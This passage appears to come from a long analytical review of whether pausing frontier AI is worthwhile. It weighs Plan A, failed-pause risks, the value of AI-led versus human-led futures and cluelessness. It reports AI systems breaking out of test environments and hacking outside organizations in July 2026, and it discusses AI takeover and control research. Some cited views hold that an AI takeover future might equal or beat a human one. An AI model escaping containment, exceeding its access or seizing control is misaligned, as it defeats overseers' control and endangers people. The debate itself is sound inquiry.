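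China's willingness to join is therefore central, and the early signs are poor. Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). The state-run Global Times treated Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to protect American companies' market position (*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026). Both were reacting to calls from American executives, and China's government might respond differently to a formal offer to limit both countries equally. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts the terms of a stricter halt, concedes that there is "not yet political will" for it. Kokotajlo himself gave Plan A only an 18% chance of happening.

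Pause advocates have an answer that doesn't depend on China agreeing first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause, in which one company stops training, invites others to follow, and resumes if they don't. Its researchers work on alignment and products in the meantime. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was persuading others, which companies are not used to doing. Bostrom also finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use some of its lead to work on safety, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But a pause that ends then can't provide the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

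### What happens when a pause ends

A pause on training new models may leave chip factories running and researchers inventing better methods. When it ends, developers can use all the chips and methods that have accumulated, and AI may advance much faster than if nobody had paused.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson applied this objection to Plan A, which limits advances in software while the supply of computing power grows. In the scenario, computing power increases a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Larsen and his colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times faster). In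 the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo guessed that a tenfold increase would make the burst only about three times faster. It would then take about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040, which still leaves governments very little time to react.

Larsen and his colleagues anticipated the problem and propose that the United States build its new data centers in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, so that each country could easily destroy the other's if the deal failed. Davidson doubts that leaders would order the attack, because by 2040 retaliation would wreck much of their own economies, and he thinks a few days of hesitation might be too long. He leans toward the reverse arrangement, in which countries stop building chips and data centers and let software improve slowly. However, software is easier to steal, and larger models may be easier to make safe because developers have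 enough computing power to use designs whose reasoning people can read. Davidson is unsure which arrangement is safer. He would start by limiting hardware because governments can always allow more data centers later but would find it very hard to tear down existing ones.

He also points out that the harm from a failed pause depends on how dangerous AI was to begin with. If a rapid burst of self-improvement is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly make things worse. A failed pause could do much more harm if that likelihood is 10%.

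*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown, and 95% with a well-executed Plan A. It also gives the Plan A deal a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, and a 20% chance of being overtaken by a secret project. Suppose these two failures never happen together and always end in catastrophe. The deal then survives 30% of the time, and the chance of a great future is 0.30 × 95%, or 28.5%. Even under these harsh assumptions, that is higher than the 20% chance with no slowdown.

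An optimist who puts the chance of a great future at 90% without a slowdown would get a different result. If half of all deals break down, and the chance is 95% when a deal holds and 70% when it breaks down, then signing a deal gives an overall chance of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70%, or 82.5%, which is worse than 90%. The pessimist and the optimist can therefore agree that half of deals will fail and still disagree about whether to sign one.

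A pause might also never end. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that the system built to enforce it could become totalitarian. On the cosmic view, permanently giving up advanced AI could also be a catastrophe if people need it to reach the stars or survive other dangers. The risk is greatest under a tight global ban, because development could not continue in any country. Plan A is less exposed because it aims to keep AI advancing through the 2030s.

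### Other dangers during the wait

Humanity faces dangers besides AI, and well-behaved superintelligence might help with them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risk, which accumulates as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from transition risk, which comes from passing through a change. Pausing AI adds to the state risk from these other dangers in the hope of reducing the transition risk from superintelligence.

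At a background risk of 20% a century, a two-year wait carries a risk of about 0.4%, and a ten-year wait about 2.2%. If the background risk would continue after AI arrived, the break-even formula already accounts for it through a shorter expected future. But if safe AI would end that risk, waiting lowers the chance of a good future by those amounts, and a ten-year pause would have to reduce the danger from AI by more than 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

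This objection depends almost entirely on dangers that people create, because the natural ones are so small. Some of the human-made dangers would grow as AI improved. Bostrom expects that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons or set off a major war, while new medicines would take years to get through clinical trials. He sees this as a reason to keep a late pause short. It is also a reason to pause before such systems exist, if developers actually stop.

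### What people learn by using AI

Barnett doubts that a delay would make AI much safer, based on the history of other technologies. Aircraft, cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer, he says, because people used them widely, saw what went wrong, and corrected it in the next version. He argues that laboratory tests and abstract thought could not have replaced that experience. He thinks language models are becoming safer in the same way, since newer ones are better at doing what users want and following safety rules. He sees no evidence that their good behavior is deceptive.

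That history involves failures that people survived. After a plane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage and engineers can change the design, but nobody could do so after an AI system had killed everyone or taken permanent control. Barnett would reply that smaller failures come first and give warning. Some smaller failures did occur in July 2026, when AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organizations. Developers could learn from these incidents, as Barnett would expect. But the incidents also suggest that good behavior in ordinary conversations is a weak guide to what AI agents will do when working on their own. Kokotajlo complained in August that OpenAI had released few details, which limited what anyone else could learn.

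The objection is stronger against some pauses than others. If companies stop training new models but keep selling the ones they have, people can go on finding and fixing faults. They may even learn more between releases, since, as one reader told Barnett, a technology that changes very quickly is harder to adapt to. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the economy would still double roughly every year under Plan A, which would give people plenty of experience with AI. A ban on using AI, or a long halt before anyone had built the systems that matter, would take away much more of this chance to learn.

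### A worked example

All these mechanisms could operate at once, so a person deciding about a particular pause has to estimate how likely it is to help overall. Suppose that a pause will reduce existential risk by 2 percentage points if it goes well and increase it by 3 points if it goes badly. Let q be the probability that it goes well. The expected reduction in risk, in percentage points, is

2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3

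The expected change in risk is zero when q is 0.60. At 0.65 the pause reduces risk by an expected 0.25 percentage points, and at 0.55 it increases risk by the same amount. If the chance of a good future starts at 90% and that future would last a billion years, 0.25 points is worth about 2.8 million years of delay. Two people who differ only over whether q is 0.55 or 0.65 therefore disagree about the value of the pause by more than five million years, and each thinks the other's choice would be a disaster.

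Assuming a billion-year future turned a small disagreement into an enormous one, but it doesn't help us estimate whether China would sign a treaty or how quickly inspectors could detect cheating. It also hardly changes the value of q at which a pause becomes worthwhile. Counting the lost time, a two-year pause needs a q just above 0.60 if the future lasts a billion years, and about 0.67 if it lasts only 500.

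The sizes of the two effects matter more. If a failed pause would add 1 point of risk instead of 3, the pause would be worth trying at any q above one-third. If it would add 6 points, q would have to exceed three-quarters. Advocates can therefore strengthen the case for a pause by making failure less harmful, for example by limiting the build-up of chips, as well as by making success more likely. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can estimate q when the effects reach so far into the future.

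### Speeding up all progress by a year

Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* challenges a simpler argument for speed, that progress has made lives better and so more of it sooner would be better still. Ord imagines moving all of civilization forward by a year, including its science, economy, institutions and morals. Whether that is good depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose civilization has ten years left, and life improves steadily, so that the first year is worth 1 unit, the second 2, and so on up to 10. The total is 55. If progress jumps ahead by a year, people skip the year worth 1. If civilization still ends on the same date, they gain a final year worth 11, and the total rises to 65. But if progress also brings the end forward by a year, nothing replaces the skipped year, and the total falls to 54.

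Faster progress wouldn't change when the sun dies or an asteroid hits, but it might bring on a nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or a slow decline into bureaucracy sooner. Ord thinks both kinds of ending are plausible and doesn't try to say which is more likely.

The example also explains his result that a 10% chance of a fixed date is enough if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones. Let f be the chance that the date is fixed, a the value of the present year and b the value of the extra year at the end. Speeding up always loses a and gains b with probability f, so it is worthwhile when f is greater than a/b. An accelerationist who expects the final years to be a trillion times as good as today's needs only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the date is fixed. A belief in a cosmic future can therefore defend the case for faster progress against Ord's objection, but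 the gain is a single extra year, which is worth very little compared with a small change in the chance of surviving at all.

Without that rescue, the simple case is incomplete, because historians can show that progress made past lives longer and richer, but not whether it is also bringing the end closer. Ord says economists often miss this problem because their models assume progress continues forever, so there is always another, better year to bring forward. In *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies?*, a reader wondered whether the argument works only for people who value the distant future as much as the present. Ord had answered in the paper that someone who cares less about later years may still prefer faster progress, but out of impatience and at the expense of people who live later.

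None of this proves that anyone should pause AI. Even if progress makes the end come sooner, slowing everything by a year adds only one more year like the present. Ord's argument is also compatible with protecting progress from collapse, since a civilization that keeps improving may be better than one that stagnates, however each ends.

### Changing the order of technologies

A pause on AI is an attempt at differential progress, which means advancing some technologies before others. It aims to have alignment research, defenses against engineered diseases, and methods of inspecting data centers ready before superintelligence arrives. The order in which technologies advance can affect whether humanity survives, as well as when things happen. Ord points out an uncomfortable consequence for people who favor progress in general. If advancing everything together would do harm, but advancing some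 parts would do good, then advancing the remaining parts must do more harm than advancing everything.

Whether to hold back AI depends on how far people can separate its benefits from its dangers. A commenter on Barnett's essay suggested speeding up specialized tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models. Barnett disagreed, arguing that curing diseases takes factories, supply chains and many kinds of labor as well as discoveries, so the systems that would help most are general-purpose agents. The ability of these agents to do many jobs is also why they worry people.

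Plan A's designers expect capable AI systems to do much of the alignment work, so pausing too early would also hold back the safety research that the pause is meant to protect. They would rather let AI improve slowly and use as much of it as possible for work on safety. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, puts the chance of a great future at only 50% under a cruder limit on computing power, which would restrict safety research along with everything else.

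## Ask whose future is counted and whether it would be good

The break-even formula treats the future as either good or worthless, which leaves out two possibilities. AI systems might take control from humanity and build a flourishing civilization of their own. Or some civilization, human or not, might spread to other stars and create more misery than happiness. Either possibility changes what a pause is worth, even if we know exactly how the pause would affect the odds of survival.

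### Barnett's replacement argument

Barnett, who wants faster AI, begins his answer to readers who accept Bostrom's arithmetic with a case that he thinks Bostrom's reasoning fits well. A giant asteroid would kill everyone and might stop complex life from evolving again, so deflecting it would make it more likely that life from Earth eventually settles space.

An AI that killed humanity would presumably keep running, build its own civilization, and perhaps spread through the galaxies that humans would have settled. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". Eight billion people would die, which he considers an absolute disaster, but the universe would not be empty. Someone who holds the impersonal view and counts all good lives equally has no obvious reason to prefer human lives.

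He concludes that the loss to weigh against the benefits of AI is eight billion lives, far fewer than Bostrom's 10²³. Those benefits could also reach billions of people, so whether to pause depends on ordinary estimates of risk and delay rather than on astronomical stakes. He adds that any AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would be powerful enough to cure aging. A commenter named Aaron replied that destroying humanity would be easier, because it could be a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale, while curing aging is a narrow goal.

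Barnett has shown that human extinction is not automatically an astronomical loss, but it might still be one. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers more than extinction. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a paper on whether the long-term future is good, quotes a 2013 version that includes destroying life's "potential for desirable future development". An AI built on Earth is Earth-originating intelligent life, so replacing humans with one would not end such life. It could still destroy that potential if what the AI did with the galaxies was not desirable.

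His argument also covers only AI that can keep itself running without people. Toby Tremlett, replying to Barnett, pointed out that people might use a weaker system to make a biological weapon that kills everyone. The power stations would then fail and the AI would stop too, leaving the Earth as empty as an asteroid strike would. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, noted that even after an asteroid strike the galaxies might not go to waste, because aliens might settle them. If successors of any kind make up for the loss of humanity, the case for deflecting the asteroid is also weaker.

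### Whether an AI civilization would be worth having

Many of Barnett's critics say that AI systems might not be conscious. A galaxy of machines that felt nothing would be what Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this objection gives biology a special status that nobody has justified. In his earlier essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he points out that octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different animals, it is probably not rare. He also notes that leading theories explain consciousness by the way a mind processes information, which a computer could imitate.

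The octopus is fair evidence that consciousness does not require a human brain. It is weaker evidence that computers could be conscious, since octopuses and humans both have living nervous systems shaped by natural selection. Even a civilization of conscious AIs could be worth little, or worse than nothing. Dylan Richardson, another of Barnett's readers, suggested that AI minds might have only brief flashes of experience, or suffer constantly except when a human approves of them.

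Other critics worry about what goals an AI would pursue. Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes in the 2024 essay, wrote that people who feel warmly toward AI successors think of them as children, but that corporations would be just as good a comparison. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. Barnett answers that AI systems learn from human writing and will probably pick up human ideas of what is valuable, even if their preferences differ from ours. He also doubts that humans would do much better by a utilitarian's standards, because few people are utilitarians, most want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and they breed other conscious creatures mainly for food.

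Greenblatt replied beneath the essay that ordinary preferences matter less than Barnett supposes, because most of the value in a vast future would come from the minority who deliberately try to create it. He imagined that 10% of people care about using huge amounts of computing power for good, while the other 90% compete for status. If the 90% spent their money on fine land or the best-looking stars, the 10% could buy most of the computing power cheaply. The future's value would then depend mostly on whether anyone with good aims has resources to spend, and Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to agree with him more than AI systems would.

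Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point with a toy model in a comment on the same essay. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them in equal measure, including Shah's. If AI follows humanity's values, his get a weight of one in a thousand. Now suppose an unaligned AI instead has S sets drawn at random from the million. His values have an S in a million chance of being included, and get a weight of 1/S if they are, so their expected weight is one in a million, whatever S is. Anyone who shares some of humanity's present values therefore does worse, on average, if AI's values are drawn at random.

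Barnett replied that each human generation also draws its values again. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 or 1,000 years ago, yet few people treat the next generation as a catastrophe. He also thinks wanting to create good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of mind would come up with, not a one-in-a-million draw. Shah accepted that human values drift, but he expects future humans to have much more in common with him than an unaligned AI would. Shah's model cannot settle this because it assumes the AI's values are a random draw, and the values of an AI trained on human writing would not be random.

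An AI that seizes power is also not a typical AI. In the discussion under Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), Greenblatt argued that a successful takeover would be strong evidence that the developers had failed to give the AI the values they intended. Barnett disagreed, noting that people also deceive each other to get power. But most of us would not choose to put those people in charge.

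Many people openly prefer a human future simply because it is human. Barnett calls this view "human species preservationism" and rejects it as a bias toward one species. The view gives a straightforward reason to fear replacement by AI, but it conflicts with the premise behind Bostrom's calculation, that a good life counts the same whoever lives it. Someone who refuses to count AI lives because they are not human therefore cannot also claim that utilitarian arithmetic requires a pause.

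Greenblatt's argument does not depend on that preference. In the 2023 exchange, he said he would be reasonably happy to hand the universe to aliens, and guessed that doing so would keep 50% to 90% of the value of human control. For AI systems that had taken over, he guessed 10% to 30%. He also thought that a takeover would probably leave humans alive, and that their extinction would not make it much worse from a cosmic point of view, since his concern is what happens to the rest of the universe.

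### How the assigned values change the verdict

These disagreements are about one number, the value of an AI-led future compared with a human-led one. If an empty universe is worth 0, a human-led future is worth 100, and an AI-led future is worth *a*, then replacing one percentage point of takeover risk with an equal chance of a human-led future is worth 0.01 × (100 − *a*).

The table shows the result for four values of a. The last column converts the result into years of delay, assuming the future lasts a billion years, a pause raises the chance of human control from 90% to 91%, and AI is in control otherwise.

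| Value of an AI-led future | Value of cutting takeover risk by one point | Delay that would cancel it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | About 11 million years |
| 50 | 0.5 | About 5 million years |
| 100 | 0 | None |
| 120 | −0.2 | None: the cut does as much harm as 2 million years of delay |

The first row is Bostrom's case. In the second, an AI-led future is half as good as a human-led one, but the acceptable delay is still far longer than any pause under discussion. Barnett's conclusion holds only when the two futures are almost exactly equal in value. For a two-year delay to outweigh a one-point cut in takeover risk, the value of *a* would have to be above about 99.99998. David Denkenberger made the same objection to Barnett, saying the two futures were extremely unlikely to have exactly the same value.

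The last row weakens the case for a pause as much as the first row strengthens it. Anyone who thinks an AI-led future would be slightly better than a human-led one has a reason, based on the cosmic future, to oppose a pause that prevents AI takeover. Greenblatt said in 2023 that people he would trust had probably spent less than three years of full-time work, in total, on how much worse an AI takeover would be than human control. He had spent about a day on it.

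The value of a also determines which other risks are worth accepting. If a is 50, adding one point of risk from a disaster that leaves the universe empty cancels a two-point reduction in takeover risk. A pause that made takeover less likely but gave people more time to start a civilization-ending war could fail this test even if it reduced the total risk to humans.

Barnett gave his own figures in the 2023 exchange, though he said he had not thought about them much. He put aligned AI built immediately at 100%, aligned AI built in a century at 50%, unaligned AI built immediately at 15%, and unaligned AI built in a century at 25%. The 15% figure is within Greenblatt's range. On these numbers, even if waiting a century guaranteed alignment, it would be worthwhile only if AI built now had less than about a 41% chance of being aligned.

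A reader asked why aligned AI should lose half its value by arriving late. Barnett replied that he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people, relationships and values that exist now, many of which will be gone in a century. That concern is reasonable, but it means his 15% and 50% are not estimates of what a neutral utilitarian should think. His replacement argument and his personal scores rely on different moral views, so combining them would be a mistake.

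Some people would score certain AI-led futures far above 120. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could become wiser and more virtuous than people and should eventually make most important decisions. He guesses that a future without this handover would be worth less than 10% as much as one run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories. That future would be worth less than 10% as much as one run on the correct theory, if there is one. If a human-led future scores 100, the best AI-led future would then score more than 10,000.

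But he has in mind AI systems that people have tested and found to be aligned, coherent, and willing to change their minds about morality. An AI that had seized power would not be aligned. A pause could help by giving people time to test for the other two qualities, but he worries that it could also do harm by making people less willing to hand over control at all. Greenblatt prefers to keep humans in charge for longer, because they could still choose worthy successors later, after more thought. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would use that option well, since they seldom consult moral philosophy about large decisions now.

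Human-led futures also vary in how good they would be. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thought that one person or a small group using AI to seize control of the world could plausibly be worse than AI taking control, because future systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. He presented this as a rough note and still regarded AI takeover as a serious risk. A pause that prevented an AI takeover by concentrating power in a few governments or companies might therefore gain much less than the table suggests.

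### Whether human control would last

Barnett has a second argument for readers who are sure that an AI-led future would be worse. He says that to matter on a cosmic scale, a pause has to change the distant future permanently. If humans will eventually lose control to AI anyway, preventing a takeover now gains them only decades or centuries, which is almost nothing on that scale. He doubts that anyone could show that a pause would have a permanent effect, for the same reason that he distrusts long-range forecasts about housing policy.

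Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control eventually, but replied that even if this were 99.9999999% likely, the remaining chance would keep the stakes astronomical. He is right if the comparison is with people alive today, because a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10²³ lives is worth 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the present population.

A tiny chance of lasting human control can outweigh the interests of everyone alive and still fail to justify a pause, because the pause also delays a vast future that is likely to be fairly good under AI. Suppose an AI-led future is worth 50, the future lasts a billion years, and a pause cuts the risk of takeover by one percentage point. If humans who avoid a takeover now have a 1% chance of keeping control for good, that cut justifies about 100,000 years of delay. If the chance is one in a billion, as in Denkenberger's example,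 the cut justifies about four days.

Barnett's point makes no difference to this calculation if an AI-led future is worth nothing. When human control is almost certain to end, a pause delays hardly any good future, so its gain and its loss shrink together.

Whether control could last depends partly on whether advanced AI would let someone permanently fix a civilization's values, which is often called value lock-in. In 2023, Barnett listed value lock-in among the ideas on which he thought he disagreed with most effective altruists. Greenblatt guessed that uncertainty about the very distant future should reduce the importance of influencing it to roughly 10% or 1% of its face value, far above 10⁻³⁰. Neither had much evidence, but lock-in is a specific mechanism by which influence could last, and housing policy has no comparable mechanism.

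### When a bigger future makes survival worse

All these scores assume that a human-led future is better than an empty universe. Suppose that 99% of future lives are good, and that the other 1% contain so much suffering that each cancels out a hundred good ones. The average life is then worth minus one-hundredth of a good life. With 10²³ people, the total is as bad as the loss of 10²¹ good lives. A larger population would make the total worse, so in this case the size of the future is a reason against survival.

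The break-even formula also reverses if v, the value of a year, is negative, because canceling v means dividing both sides by it, and dividing by a negative number flips the inequality. If the future is bad on average, a pause does harm if it makes survival more likely, but the delay itself does good because it shortens that future. The accelerationist argument about wasted starlight and the pause advocate's argument about extinction both require v to be positive.

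Like Bostrom, the philosopher Nick Beckstead assumes that the future would be good, since he measures the value of survival by how long humanity might last. MacAskill and another philosopher, Hilary Greaves, say openly that they assume people will on average have significantly positive welfare. *Axiological Cluelessness* sets out the evidence for this optimism before questioning it. People live longer than they used to, fewer children die of infectious diseases, and more families have clean water and enough food. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people have widened their moral concern from their own tribe to all of humanity. Most people also seem to find their lives worth living.

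The paper mainly objects that these trends cover a few centuries, while the future in question lasts millions or billions of years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell toward chance within about five years. Climate and population projections seldom go much beyond a century. The paper also cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge and that nobody can predict new knowledge without already having it.

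Human lives are also only part of the total. Many researchers think most wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment, and many argue the same about farmed animals. A spacefaring civilization might take animals with it, or create digital minds in far greater numbers than people. Their welfare could decide whether the future was good, and we can learn little about it from the usual evidence of human progress.

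*Axiological Cluelessness* argues that people who know nothing about whether the distant future will be good should give equal probability to each good future and to an equally bad counterpart. The expected value of the long-term future is then zero, so preventing extinction is valuable only for its benefits to people alive now. On that assumption, the spending on biological risks that Thorstad examined costs more per year of life than the best global health charities in all but one of the estimates, often over ten times more.

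But most of the original case still holds if a good future is slightly more likely than a bad one. In one of the paper's models, which assumes 10¹⁶ future years of human life, preventing extinction beats those charities in most of the estimates once the chance of a good future reaches 50.1%. At those odds, the expected balance is about 10¹³ good years, roughly 25 times what everyone alive today would lose at 50 years each. The probability required depends on how many people will live in the future. If there will be as few as Geruso and Spears project, the future cannot have astronomical value even if it is certain to be good.

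Equal odds of a good and a bad future are hard to defend. A perfect dystopia may be as possible as a perfect utopia, but people try to bring about utopia and avoid dystopia, and that tendency remains even when detailed forecasts fail. Guthmann told Barnett that someone who knew only what a rainforest looked like could not name its animals but could guess that they ate and drank. Factory farming is the best reason not to take much comfort from this. Few people want animals to suffer, yet people's demand for cheap meat has caused enormous suffering. It seems fair to expect a future somewhat better than nothing, but not to treat that as established.

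Uncertainty about whether the future would be good matters less for AI than for asteroids. If some civilization will fill the galaxies whether or not humans remain in control, as Barnett argues against Bostrom, we can judge a policy by which civilization would be better, without deciding whether either is better than nothing. Greaves and MacAskill make this argument in a passage that *Axiological Cluelessness* quotes. If a human-led future were worth −100 and an AI-led one −150, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point would gain half a unit of value, the same as if the values were 100 and 50.

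A pause to prevent an AI takeover could be worthwhile even if the future is likely to be bad, as long as the takeover would make it worse. But if the future is likely to be bad, the cosmic future could not justify a pause to prevent an engineered plague from killing everyone, though the eight billion people alive now would still have good reason to want one.

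## Decide what to do when the direction cannot be estimated

The worked example of a pause requires an estimate of q, the probability that the pause goes well. If the effects last for millions of years, estimating q may be impossible. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. It is worse than ordinary uncertainty because nobody can tell whether an act makes the long-term future better or worse, and no estimate seems more justified than its rivals. If we are clueless about a pause, neither accelerationists nor pause advocates can cite the cosmic future as a reason for their position.

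### Unknown effects that cancel, and reasons that conflict

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, which allows her descendant Adolf Hitler to be born. Since almost any act can change who is born, someone who judges acts by all their consequences seems unable to tell whether even sparing her was right.

Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that in many cases like this, which she called simple cluelessness, the uncertainty doesn't prevent us from deciding what to do. Helping an old woman across the road might lead, through a chain of delays and chance meetings, to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past her. Nobody has reason to think one act is more likely than the other to have that result, so the unknown effects cancel in expectation, and the benefit to the woman can decide whether to help her.

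Greaves used the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are serious reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no agreed way to weigh them. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) borrows an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in which a donor can buy malaria nets or pay for treats for critically ill children. The nets save lives, but the resulting larger population might speed up technological progress, or it might use up resources and destabilize governments. These mechanisms aren't symmetric, so the donor can't assume that their effects cancel out.

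Pausing AI is a complex case too, because the extra time for safety research has to be weighed against the damage if an agreement breaks down. Evidence about how fast safety research goes is little help in estimating how likely an agreement is to collapse, and nobody has a formula for trading off the benefit against the risk.

### Using a range of probabilities

One way to represent this uncertainty is to use every probability that the evidence allows instead of a single one. In the earlier example, a pause cuts existential risk by 2 percentage points if it goes well and adds 3 if it goes badly. If q is the probability that it goes well, the expected reduction is 5q − 3 points. If the evidence allows any q from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected reduction ranges from −0.5 to +0.5 points, so expected value doesn't determine whether pausing is better than not pausing.

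Kollin and colleagues work through the donor's choice in the same way. They give the nets an immediate benefit of 10 and the treat a benefit of 1. The distant future is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. If the donor pays for the treat, the chance of running out is 30%, so the total is 1 − 30 + 35, or 6. If the donor buys nets, the chance could be anything from 30% to 80%, so the total could be anything from 15 down to −60. They conclude that one option is better only if it does at least as well on every admissible probability and better on some. Under the matching rule for choice, which philosophers call maximality, an option is permissible unless another is better in this sense. The donor may therefore choose either, since nets do better than the treat on some admissible probabilities and worse on others.

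This is different from a tie. Any small advantage should settle a choice between exactly equal options, but it usually can't if the options cannot be compared. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, gives the example of someone who has no idea whether a pause would raise or lower existential risk, and who gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter calling for one. If the number rises to 40,000, the case for a pause is slightly stronger, but DiGiovanni thinks this person should still have no view. If the extra signatures raise every admissible q by 0.01, for instance, the effect of the pause then ranges from −0.45 to +0.55 points, which still includes both harm and benefit.

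A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a discussion of one of Mogensen's papers, replied that even someone with very wide bounds must have an average estimate in mind. In the pause example the average is 0.6, where the pause does neither good nor harm. But if the range ended at 0.72 instead of 0.70, the average would be 0.61 and the pause would be worthwhile. The average therefore depends on an arbitrary choice, since nobody could defend 0.70 over 0.72.

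### Futures that nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni believes that the ranges should be very wide because of what he calls unawareness. People can describe many possible futures only vaguely, and other futures have never occurred to them at all. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, set out the argument in three steps:

- To prefer one act over another for the good of everyone, you need some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
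- If your picture of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason.
- Everyone's picture of the consequences across the whole cosmos is that coarse.

He concludes that impartial concern for everyone, everywhere and at all times, never justifies choosing one act over another. People can still act on compassion or a rule against lying, so this doesn't mean that nothing matters.

He defends the third step, which is the most relevant to AI policy, in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). A phrase such as "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which machines turn everything into paperclips and one in which they leave humanity 1% of the reachable universe. Nobody knows how to weigh all the variants. There is also bias in which possibilities people think of. Someone who works for a pause campaign, for example, probably hears about new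 dangers from AI every week but seldom hears about new ways for a pause to backfire.

DiGiovanni's example of the problem is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad goals. In one of his cases, the research cuts the chance of a takeover by rogue AI by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a future run by benevolent humans by 1 point, with small changes in the chances of other outcomes. If the human future is worth 2.0 and the rogue AI future 0.7, the research raises expected value by 0.0058. If the human future is worth only 0.2, the research lowers it by 0.0122. In another case, complacency among AI companies turns a half-point cut in takeover risk into a half-point increase, which again changes the effect on expected value from positive to negative.

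He admits that his numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and says that this is the point, since nobody has better ones. The example shows that the sign can flip if the ranges are that wide, but not that they must be that wide. Someone with good reason to think benevolent humans would do better than rogue AI can reject the 0.2, in which case the first case no longer counts against the research.

Greaves and William MacAskill reject ranges this wide. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this unjustified confidence, because attempts to prevent a disaster can also cause one. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research on dangerous germs might help someone make a weapon. The debate about pausing gives them some support. Davidson argued that Plan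 A's design could make a failure more sudden, and if careful planners can introduce such a danger, they may well have missed others.

### Acting on a best guess

In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* that the competition drw 76 essays, and that the judges saw promise in the winners but had not significantly changed their minds. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, another of Kollin's co-authors. All three had already defended cluelessness in print, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument withstood the critiques.

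Dickens, the donor to pause campaigns, made the shortlist by arguing that people should act on their best guess. He points out that people eat sandwiches even though nobody can list everything that might happen afterwards. Geopolitical forecasters can't list every possibility either, but they still give single numbers, and some are more accurate than others. He thinks forecasting the far future is a harder version of the same task, and he sees no point at which guessing becomes illegitimate. He would feel he had learned something if the open letter gained signatures faster than he expected.

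DiGiovanni replies that different reasonable ways of filling the gaps would change the verdict about the galaxies but not the one about the sandwich, and that this difference is what matters. He accepts that people have to choose something, but says this doesn't give them an impartial reason for what they choose. That seems right. An official who settles on a best guess of 0.61 for q can order a pause without being irrational, but she can't claim that the prospect of a billion years of human flourishing clearly supports her decision.

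Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, argues that even a clueless person can reject some options. Suppose you have no idea whether a claim is true. You can save 100 people if it is true, save 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither gamble is better than saving the one person at every probability. But if you toss a coin to choose between the gambles, you save 50 people in expectation whatever the probability is, so choosing to save only one would be a mistake.

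The same reasoning can rule out some half-measures. Suppose a weak pause has 40% of the full pause's effect but also adds 0.1 points of risk however things turn out. Its effect runs from −0.3 to +0.1 points. It does better than a full pause if q is 0.5 and better than no pause if q is 0.7, so neither alternative always beats it. But a lottery with a 40% chance of a full pause and a 60% chance of no pause would have an expected effect of −0.2 to +0.2 points, which is 0.1 points better than the weak pause at every q.

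Thornley advises choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one admissible probability. In the example, the full pause is best if q is above 0.6 and no pause is best if it is below, so his rule allows either. He doesn't recommend making the decision by lottery, and no government would do so. In practice, he writes, clueless people should choose some probabilities and maximize expected value, which is close to what Dickens recommends. Thornley conceded in the comments that one of his tests for spotting bad options doesn't work.

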